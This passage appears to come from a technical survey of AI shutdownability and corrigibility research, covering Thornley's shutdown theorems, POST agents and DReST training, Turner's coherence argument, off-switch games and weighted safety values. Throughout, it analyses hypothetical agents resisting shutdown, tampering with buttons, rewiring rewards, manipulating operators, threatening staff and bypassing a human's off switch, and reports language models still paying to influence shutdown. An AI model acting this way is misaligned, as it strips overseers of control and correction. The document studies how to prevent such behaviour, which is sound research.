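Carey and Everitt compare proposals by putting each agent into the same model and working out how the human fares. Another method starts from the agent's preferences, with a proof that any agent meeting certain conditions will try to influence its shutdown button. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must therefore break at least one of those conditions, so researchers can sort proposals by the condition each one breaks.

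Thornley took this approach in 2024 with three theorems. He calls the work "constructive decision theory" because it concerns which preferences people should build into artificial agents, not which are rational. For each condition in the theorems, he asks whether anyone could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would keep the agent open to shutdown. He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Violating a condition also isn't enough by itself, because an agent with muddled preferences violates several and may still disable its shutdown button.

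### Prevent, leave or cause

In Thornley's first model, an agent knows that someone may press its shutdown button at the next step. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.3 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.8 if it tries to cause one. The three actions differ only in this probability, so tampering uses up no resources that the agent will need later.

A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, and a lottery is a set of trajectories with the probabilities that the agent assigns to them. The theorem has six conditions:

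- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what will follow each action, including its own next choice, and judges the action by that prediction.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button, it is indifferent between them.
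- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

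Now suppose the agent would rather stay on than shut down. The proof runs as follows:

1. The agent doesn't care about tampering as such, so it rates staying on equally highly whether or not it tampered. The same holds for shutting down.
2. By Transitivity, it therefore prefers staying on to shutting down after any of the three actions.
3. By Backward Induction, it treats each action as a gamble between these two results. It has a 70% chance of staying on if it leaves the button alone, 90% if it tries to prevent a press and 20% if it tries to cause one.
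4. By Better Chances, it prefers the gamble with the 90% chance, so it reliably tries to prevent a press.

By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get the button pressed. Only an agent with no preference either way has no reason, under Better Chances, to change the odds of a press.

### Discrimination and patience

Thornley's next theorem shows why a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. It adds Completeness, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which the agent has no preference but isn't indifferent either. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. If the salary for one of two jobs rises by £100, a person who was exactly indifferent between them will take that job, but a person with a preferential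 gap may still be unable to choose.

His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. By Completeness it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most one long run. At most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run are therefore ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. So in many situations it will want the button either pressed or left unpressed.

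The first theorem assumed that tampering uses up nothing the agent needs. Thornley's last theorem considers whether an agent would still tamper when tampering does use up something it needs. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that, after finding 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or idles for a step first. Then it would give up the 50 facts to avoid shutting down at the second step, if it could then find 101.

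How much it would give up depends on how heavily it discounts the future. If a fact at the second step is worth a fixed fraction of a fact at the first, the sums are:

| Value of a fact one step later | Most facts the agent would give up now to find 101 at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 |

Developers could train an agent so impatient that it never finds tampering worthwhile, but an agent that cares little about later steps is bad at any job that takes planning. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. Thornley thinks this approach depends on whether people can ensure that tampering always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

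Developers could also train the agent to dislike tampering, which violates the condition about button manipulation. Thornley worries that the agent may learn separate aversions to the tampering methods it encountered in training, and so have no objection to making a decoy button, or that it may learn a general aversion that is too weak. An aversion strong enough to outweigh a gain of 50 facts is enough in training if tampering never gains the agent more than 30, but not if the agent later sees a chance to gain 1,000. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to measure how broad or strong an aversion is.

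### Which condition each proposal breaks

Thornley himself identifies which condition of his theorems each of four proposals gives up: utility indifference, aversion to tampering, impatience and incomplete preferences. The other entries in this table follow from his definitions.

| Proposal | What it gives up | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | The agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working |
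| Aversion to tampering | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The aversion is too narrow or too weak |
| Impatience | Patience | The agent is less useful |
| Incomplete preferences | Completeness | The agent passes up gains from running longer |
| CIRL | The assumption that tampering changes only the odds of a press | The agent has a wrong account of human values |
| A belief that shutdown is impossible | The assumption that the agent thinks its actions affect the odds | The agent discovers the truth, or the false belief spreads |
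| Shutdown-seeking AI | Nothing | The agent misbehaves so that people shut it down |

Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence because the compensation for shutdown rises and falls with the agent's prospects. If the agent on the building site gets a better crane, it also values shutting down more, although shutting down itself hasn't changed.

CIRL is outside the first theorem for a different reason. The theorem assumes that tampering changes only how likely the agent is to stay on, but in CIRL it can also change what staying on is worth. In the earlier off-switch example, if the agent leaves the switch alone and a perfect human doesn't use it, the action must be good, so staying on is worth 10. If the agent has disabled the switch, staying on is worth 0 on average.

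Shutdown-seeking AI, a proposal by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, breaks none of the conditions. They would give the agent the goal of shutting itself down and have it do useful work to achieve that goal. The first theorem implies that such an agent reliably tries to get its shutdown button pressed, as they intend, and it has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

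It is hard to make doing the work the agent's quickest way to shut down. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier model in which every state brings a negative reward except shutdown, which brings zero. That agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but does nothing useful. Suppose developers keep the button out of its reach and promise to press it when a job is done. If each step of running brings a reward of −1 and the job takes 20 steps, working is worth −20. If threatening the staff would make them press the button in 3 steps, the threat is worth −3, so the agent would prefer it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, add that such an agent might try to ensure that nobody could ever turn it back on, and do serious harm in the process.

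Safe interruptibility is a way of training an agent, not a pattern of preferences, so it doesn't fit the table. Thornley and colleagues point out that it ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent may still learn something that leads it to resist later. They also cite a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues in a simple grid. An agent trained with Rainbow allowed interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but one trained with A2C, which adjusts the agent's policy directly, learned to resist it.

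### Turner's argument about fixed rankings

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alex Turner reached a similar conclusion by asking which utility functions would let people correct an agent. He defines corrigibility as an agent's willingness to let people modify its policy, without an incentive to manipulate them. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet certain axioms, including Completeness.

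Turner's agent has ten steps and gets a reward only for its final position, which is A, B or C. People are about to give it a new policy that will take it to A. The agent can accept this correction, or disable it and then go to any of the three positions.

If the reward depends only on the position, the agent accepts only when A is already its favourite. If it values the three positions differently, A is the favourite in one third of the possible rankings, and with a hundred positions it would be the favourite in one in a hundred. Even then the agent has no reason to accept, since it could disable the correction and walk to A. If people might want to send it to any of the three positions, it accepts every correction only if it values all three equally, and then it has no goal to pursue.

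The reward could also depend on whether people have corrected the agent. Suppose every final position is worth 5 after a correction and 3 without one. The agent now accepts any correction. But in a world where nobody plans to correct it and it can manipulate people into doing so, it will, because that raises its reward from 3 to 5. Making the two values equal would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the agent's reason to accept correction in the original world.

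One reader thought the title was too cautious and suggested it say that corrigibility is never coherent in this sense, except in trivial cases. Turner replied that he had shown this only for this model.

Another reader objected that the ranking left out an outcome in the second world, in which people haven't corrected the agent and it hasn't disabled anything. Suppose designers assign 6 to that outcome, 5 to a correction and 3 to disabling a correction. The agent then behaves well in both worlds. It accepts a planned correction because 5 is more than 3, and it doesn't provoke an unplanned one because 6 is more than 5. This works until the agent finds a way to avoid correction that the designers didn't count as disabling it, such as talking people out of it. The agent would do so because that outcome is worth 6 and accepting the correction is worth only 5. Designers would have to recognise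 every such method in advance. Thornley raises the same objection to training an aversion.

The argument also depends on what counts as an outcome. A utility function over the whole history of events, not only the final state, can penalise the act of disabling a correction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow this, so corrigibility conflicts with expected utility over end results, not with expected utility in general. Thornley's lotteries already cover whole trajectories, but his condition about button manipulation rules out such a penalty, and he then has to argue separately that violating the condition won't help enough.

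Turner also considered a reward that varies with the surroundings. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing what it is able to achieve, compared with doing nothing. Preventing an imminent shutdown greatly changes the agent's abilities, so the penalty is large, and provoking a shutdown that people weren't planning changes them too. The method therefore discourages both, though Turner found that it does so only in a narrow range of cases. He has since warned against treating a reward function as a description of a trained system's goals. On that view, developers can learn little from his count of reward functions about how often training will produce an agent that resists correction.

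### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, last revised July 2026) suggests training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent has many preferences between runs that last the same length of time before shutdown, but none between runs of different lengths.

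The fact-discovering agent would then prefer a short run with 5 facts to a short run with 4, but have no preference between a short run with 5 facts and a long run with any number of facts. All 36 pairs of a short and a long run are now preferential gaps, whereas Completeness would have allowed at most 6 ties. Thornley defines "preference" purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

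The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that agents who have them can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either version. It might swap A for B, then B for the worse version of A, and end up worse off than it started. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that such arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false, and so don't show that advanced agents will have complete preferences.

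POST covers choices between definite trajectories, but in the real world an agent can rarely be sure when it will shut down. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a principle for uncertain choices that he calls Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. Take two lotteries, X and Y, that give some probability to each of the same finite set of lengths, L. The agent reliably chooses X over Y if

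Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), adding over every length l in L

Here u(X | l) is the utility the agent expects from X if its run has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear.

Suppose an agent can disable its shutdown button at the price of 1 unit of utility:

| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a short run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Utility in a short run | 4 | 3 |
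| Utility in a long run | 10 | 9 |
| Expected utility | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Sum for Neutrality+ | 14 | 12 |

An expected utility maximiser disables the shutdown button, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone because disabling it makes the outcome worse whether the run is short or long. Cullen and colleagues compare this agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect their chance of dying at any moment, and who therefore still plans and works but makes no effort to stay alive.

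The sum has a drawback that expected utility doesn't. The agent has no preferences between runs of different lengths, so its preferences don't determine how a unit of utility in a short run compares with a unit in a long one. If training makes the agent count long runs ten times as heavily, it will accept large losses in short runs for small gains in long ones. Thornley's argument doesn't require equal weights, but the weights will affect how sensibly the agent plans.

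The sum is also close to the score for causal indifference, which leaves out the probabilities. But causal indifference uses imposed requests, and Neutrality+ uses the cases in which each length actually occurs. Taken literally, the formula brings back a version of the 2015 coin problem. Suppose the agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and an overseer shuts it down early half the time regardless of the coin. If the agent only watches the toss, short and long runs are each worth 5 on average, for a sum of 10. If it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button after tails, every long run follows heads and is worth 10. Short runs follow heads a third of the time and are worth about 3.3 on average. The sum is now 13.3, so the agent builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

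### Training agents to be neutral

Researchers can train simple agents to satisfy POST and measure the result, which is an advantage over most of its rivals. Thornley and colleagues placed agents in small grids containing coins of different values. A run ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four moves and the button adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a four-move run and a coin worth 3 in an eight-move run.

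They trained these agents with a reward they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and its reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, since the agent gets full marks for doing the best it can in either. In the other factor, λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of possible lengths and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run in the first two rounds. In the third, the best short run earns 0.9 and the best long run earns about 1.11.

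Alternating between lengths would earn the agent more reward, but it can't remember earlier rounds or tell one round from another, so its best policy is to choose a length at random each round and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward does this, provided there is more than one round.

They use two measures. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and, with two lengths, 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average fraction of the available coins it collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one:

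| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delay shutdown and take the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Delay 90% of the time and take the best coin | 0.47 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Delay half the time and take the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay half the time and always take the 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

Thornley and colleagues also don't want the agent to always avoid the delay button, because that would show a preference for short runs. A capable agent with that preference might misbehave to get itself shut down.

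In their experiments, the agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and to collect coins almost as quickly as agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent only had to master the grid it trained on. To find out whether the behaviour carries over to new situations, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with designs not used in training. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar choices.

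| Training method | Usefulness in new cases | Neutrality in new cases |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (neural network in grids) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C (neural network in grids) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RLOO (language model) | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The networks scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on usefulness than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids. Their neutrality score of about 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that chose the same length about 79% of the time in every grid would score about the same.

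These tests offer a choice between runs of known length, whereas Neutrality+ concerns choices where the length is uncertain. An agent that has learned to choose at random between a short and a long run might also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, which would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues answer that resistance in the real world only changes the probabilities of different lengths, and requires the agent to give something up. An agent that follows Neutrality+ should therefore never resist.

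The team's online summary, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a test unlike their training, which the summary also describes, the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
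| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is the most relevant evidence so far, and it is mixed. DReST training roughly halved the probability that the model would give something up to influence shutdown, but Neutrality+ requires that probability to be zero. A model that still does so in 30% of cases has become less inclined to influence shutdown without adopting Neutrality+. Some of the change could also come from a general tendency to spread choices more evenly, which would make any one option less likely to be the top choice.

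### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the proof of the first theorem but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe, because the model leaves out the shutdown request. He adds an earlier step in which a person may request shutdown, and argues that this step changes the agent's choice in two ways.

An agent that prefers to stay on can come to prefer shutting down if it learns something new. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 to the agent, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, continuing is worth 8.99, so it would rather stay on. An urgent request from its overseers might raise that estimate to 5%. Continuing is then worth −40.5, so the agent would rather shut down, and by Thornley's theorem it won't try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed.

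An agent may be indifferent to disabling a shutdown button that nobody has mentioned, but disabling it after a person has asked for shutdown is disobedience, and an agent with any regard for people's wishes will not be indifferent to that. It then violates the condition about button manipulation, even though nobody trained it to dislike tampering in particular. Thorstad thinks Thornley's worries about training that aversion arise only if we assume the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

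How far this helps depends on the agent's values. If a catastrophe counts as only −100, continuing is worth 4.5 after the same request, so the agent still wants to stay on. If the agent doesn't care about the catastrophe at all, the request gives it no reason to stop. Thornley starts from the premise that developers may fail to align an agent fully with what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still care enough to heed an emphatic warning. He is right that the theorem doesn't rule this out, but overseers who doubt an agent's values can't rely on the agent caring enough.

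Thorstad's other objection concerns what an agent loses by satisfying POST. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, that in either case they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, and that they therefore shouldn't pay. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best in a run of each length but ignores that it can make the run longer.

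In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, the neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4. If the long run offered 100 instead of 4, the neutral agent would average 51 and the ordinary agent 100, yet the neutral agent would still score 1 for usefulness. With ten equally likely lengths and coins only in the longest, it would miss 90% of the available value on average. Thorstad concludes that Cullen and colleagues have compromised on competence to get the shutdown behaviour they want. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that average coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but say that an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on that measure. A commenter on an earlier version of Thornley's proposal raised a related worry, tentatively guessing that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple an agent.

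The published papers contain a partial answer. Outside the grids, an agent that follows Neutrality+ makes the best plan it can while treating its chances of shutdown as fixed, rather than choosing at random how long to run, so most of its work needn't suffer. In the button example, it still gives up 3.8 units of expected utility (8.4 − 4.6) by leaving the button alone. That is a loss if its goals are good, though people can often avoid it by not pressing the button. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent itself has to do something to keep running. A delivery robot that treats a flat battery as shutdown would have no reason to stop and recharge unless its developers made recharging part of the job.

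### Preferences compared with consequences

The two methods can disagree about the same agent. In Example 25, an agent gets a small bonus, γ, for manipulating its operator, and the manipulation causes half of the operators who want it to stop not to say so. If the agent follows Neutrality+ and stops when asked, it will manipulate, because doing so adds γ to its utility in both a short run and a long one, which raises the sum by 2γ. It isn't trying to prevent a shutdown request, and it would behave the same way if manipulation had no effect on requests. The agent therefore passes when judged by its preferences about shutdown, but it fails in the causal framework because the operator isn't vigilant and the operator's average utility is −1/4.

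Conversely, an agent can satisfy a causal definition even if its preferences would lead it to resist shutdown. Suppose a warehouse robot strongly prefers to keep running, but its operators can cut its power with a separate switch, and it cannot reach the switch or communicate with them. The operators watch it closely, and stopping it does no harm. The robot is shutdown instructable in Carey and Everitt's sense, because a request always stops it and the operators make one whenever they should. Yet by Thornley's theorem, it would try to prevent them from pressing the switch if it ever had the chance. If its owners connect it to the internet, it may no longer be shutdown instructable, a risk that was already foreseeable from its preferences.

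Each method also needs information that the other doesn't. To calculate the operator's −1/4, a modeller must know what the operator wants and how manipulation affects their requests. Thornley's theorems need neither and apply whatever the agent's human is like, but they require confidence about how the agent would choose in situations that testers may never have tried. Thornley concludes that our confidence that an agent will leave its button alone shouldn't exceed our confidence that it breaks at least one of his conditions. That confidence can't yet be high for the two language models, which still gave something up to influence shutdown in 23% and 30% of cases on average.

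## When humans know less, agents are many, or goals must change

Carey and Everitt compared designs in a model with one agent, one human and one request to stop. Later researchers have asked what happens when the human and the agent know different things, when several agents share an overseer, and when people want to change an agent's goal instead of stopping it.

### A human who knows less than the agent

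In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters to the decision, so an agent that shares the human's goal loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) gives both the human and the agent private information. As before, the agent can act, shut itself off or wait for permission. Both receive the same payoff, and the human is perfectly rational.

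In the File Deletion Game, an assistant writes code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy, which suits version 1.0, or modern, which suits version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
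| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and stops the code. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and allows it. The average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so she lets it run on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible in this game. An assistant that wants exactly what the human wants therefore bypasses her off switch half the time, partly because waiting is its only way of telling her anything.

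An obvious remedy is to let the assistant say which code it has written. The human would then get every case right, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can report everything it has observed, at least one optimal arrangement has the agent always wait. But if the human can report everything she has observed, at least one optimal arrangement has the agent never wait. In the File Deletion Game, that arrangement also has an average payoff of 2, so the payoffs give no reason to keep the human in charge.

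An agent that knows everything relevant that the human knows doesn't need to wait either. Carey and Everitt assumed such knowledge when they proved that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, so the assumption that helps make the agent aligned also removes its reason to ask.

Smaller improvements in what people know can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

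| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Under the best plan, the assistant always asks and the human allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A immediately and ask only about type B, which she stops on version 1.0 and allows otherwise. The average rises to 4/3, but because the human knows more, the assistant asks her half as often.

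If she sees only the first digit, learning that the code is type B doesn't help her on version 1.0 or 1.1. She can't tell a payoff of −5 from a payoff of 3, so she stops the code anyway. Seeing the whole number lets her tell them apart, which makes it worth reserving the question for type B.

The result also holds for a human who infers nothing from being asked. If she sees the whole version number, she expects a payoff of −2 on version 1.0 and 0.5 on version 1.1, so she stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1. Both decisions are wrong for type A code, so waiting with it is worth (0 − 2 + 3)/3 = 1/3 on average, while running it immediately is worth 2/3. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, so an agent might gain by keeping her less informed.

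They find similar reversals with messages. Letting the agent say more, but not everything it knows, can make it wait less.

The argument that bypassing the human is best for her depends on the assistant having accurate payoffs, and Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may not capture all of her preferences. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 would destroy her photographs, making its true payoff −10, but the assistant still thinks it is −1. The plan that was optimal now averages (3 − 10 + 5 + 0)/4 = −0.5. If the assistant always waited, a human who knew the true payoffs would stop the code on both versions and get 0.

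### Several agents under one overseer

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether agents that each defer to a human will still defer when they work side by side. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, waiting for the human is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off. They define corrigibility for a group using Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its alternatives.

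In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can scrap its campaign, ask the marketing manager whether to launch it, or launch it immediately, overriding her kill switch. If both campaigns run, they split a fixed budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. Both agents want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly, though less often when more is at stake.

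Agrawal and colleagues prove that a single agent whose beliefs follow a bell curve waits if the size of its expected gain or loss is at most σ²/(2β), where σ is the standard deviation and β measures how error-prone the human is. Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects 0.48, so each would wait if it were alone.

The table gives the profit each agent expects, with the first agent's estimate first.

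| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents plan to wait, the first can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead, since the manager might otherwise run only the second campaign. Once the first has launched, the second also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random. By their own estimates, both agents end up worse off than if they had both waited, and the manager has lost her say over both campaigns.

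The same rule for waiting explains the change if each agent applies it to what its campaign *adds*. When the second campaign is already running, launching the first adds 0.4 times the difference between their profits. The first agent expects to add 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16, below the expected gain, so the agent launches. It had waited because it was uncertain, and splitting the budget reduced its uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

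If profits add up, each campaign contributes the same amount whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility is then necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility. A small departure from additive profits can break this equivalence. Suppose each campaign would earn 0.4 alone, running both earns an extra 0.15, and the agents agree on these figures. Each agent would wait if it were the only one. But if one launches, the other expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so both launching is an equilibrium despite their agreement.

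The failure depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the most profitable option, waiting could never do worse than launching, because waiting leaves her every option that launching would, and more. Agrawal and colleagues show this for agents that are certain of the profits, but the same reasoning applies to uncertain agents.

The failure also depends on how confident the agents are. If each expected its own campaign to earn 0.1 and the other to lose 0.1, neither would respond to the other's launch by launching too. Agrawal and colleagues still describe the failure as the norm. They say they found it with several other ways of combining payoffs, but they leave most of those plots for an extended version.

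### Five goals in order of priority

In both games, agents stop deferring because they value deference only for its results. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University makes deference a goal in its own right, ranked above the agent's task.

His claims for this design have changed. In a version from November 2025, he calls it the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility and suggests how developers might measure each component in current language models. In the version published in February 2026, he makes a bolder mathematical claim, "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", but is more modest about practice, saying that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

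Nayebi begins with a negative result. He considers agents that maximise a single reward added up over time, in settings with three features:

- The agent can shut down, after which it receives 0 forever.
- It can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the most it could otherwise earn per step.
- Its reward counts some catastrophic states as good.

No single reward meets all five of the 2015 requirements in every such setting. Suppose honest work earns at most 1 per step, rewiring earns 2.1 per step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Honest work is then worth at most 10, rewiring is worth 21, and shutting down is worth 0, so the agent resists shutdown and rewires itself. If the only way to get a large reward involves a catastrophe, it will do that too. Most of this follows directly from the assumptions, which make rewiring worth more than anything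 else the agent could do.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five weighted components. The weights below are illustrative, for a task score between −1 and 1 and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.5.

| Component | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 40 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | 30 |
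| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true; −1 otherwise | 20 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing | 10 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, it loses 80 on the first component. It could gain at most 40 + 10 + 2 = 52 on truthfulness, impact and the task together, so disobedience always leaves it at least 28 worse off. A lie loses 40 and can gain at most 12, also a net loss of at least 28. An action with unnecessary impact loses at least 5 and can gain at most 2, a net loss of at least 3.

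Theorem 1 covers a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, with messages added. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. Within those limits, the agent does its task as well as it can. This holds whatever each side knows, because waiting is worth more to the agent than anything it could gain by not waiting. In the File Deletion Game, such an assistant would always ask. It could also tell the human which code it had written, for an average payoff of 2, if telling her didn't count as an impact.

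The weighted sum is still one number, so ranking the components does not by itself avoid the negative result. The theorems avoid it because they always score the agent by its original five components, whereas in the negative result the agent can exchange its future rewards for larger ones. Nayebi counts a change in the agent's values as an impact, but that penalty wouldn't deter an agent that cared only about its reward after rewiring, because the rewiring would erase the penalty.

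The guarantee also requires a great deal of supervision. The agent counts as failing whenever it acts without approval, so a job with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 approvals. Switching itself off is penalised as heavily as acting without permission, so an agent that discovers a fault in itself has to wait for someone else to stop it.

#### Learned components and many rounds

A real agent would have to learn these components and would plan imperfectly. Theorem 2 covers one round with such errors. With the weights above, the probability of any failure is at most about 0.4 × (planning error + 4 × model error). If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 2%.

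The model error here is the largest mistake the agent makes about the total score in *any* possible history. The abstract instead refers to components learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average and much easier to achieve. A component could be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few rare situations, and an agent searching for high scores might find those situations.

Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds and to helpers, which inherit the five components by definition. It has three parts, each weaker than it first appears: a limit on the probability of failure, a limit on loss of control, and a condition under which the human benefits.

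The failure limit requires every margin to exceed the most the agent could gain in later rounds by breaking a rule now. With these weights, the total score in any round can range from -101 to 101. If rewards keep 95% of their value from one round to the next, the total score from later rounds could differ by as much as 3,838, while the margin for low impact is 3. The theorem applies only if rewards keep less than about 1.5% of their value from one round to the next.

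Changing the weights doesn't help much. The margin for low impact can't exceed the weight on that component, while the weights together come to at least four and a half times that weight. So the weights can work only if rewards lose more than nine-tenths of their value each round, and an agent that impatient would be useless for most long tasks. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that raising the top weight can't satisfy the condition for the deference margin once rewards keep half their value from one round to the next. Nayebi suggests capping rewards, but capping every round's total would shrink the margins too.

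The second part uses a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). Even if the agent never fails, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of this meter rising above 0.9 at some point in a ten-round run is at most about 96%, which rules out very little.

The condition for benefit requires the agent's worst average task score, when it behaves safely, to be at least as high as the best possible score. The two scores must therefore be equal, and the formula then allows no error. Nayebi's one-round results don't have this problem, so for now they are the useful part of his work.

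### A goal that accepts its own replacement

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* moves from shutdown to changes of goal. Developers usually want to correct an agent's goal and keep using it, and Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. The method takes almost any goal and changes how it rewards the agent:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates that takes no effort.
2. For each action, predict how well the original goal would be served if the agent took that action and refused any update.
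3. Pay the agent that predicted value when it chooses the action, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates.

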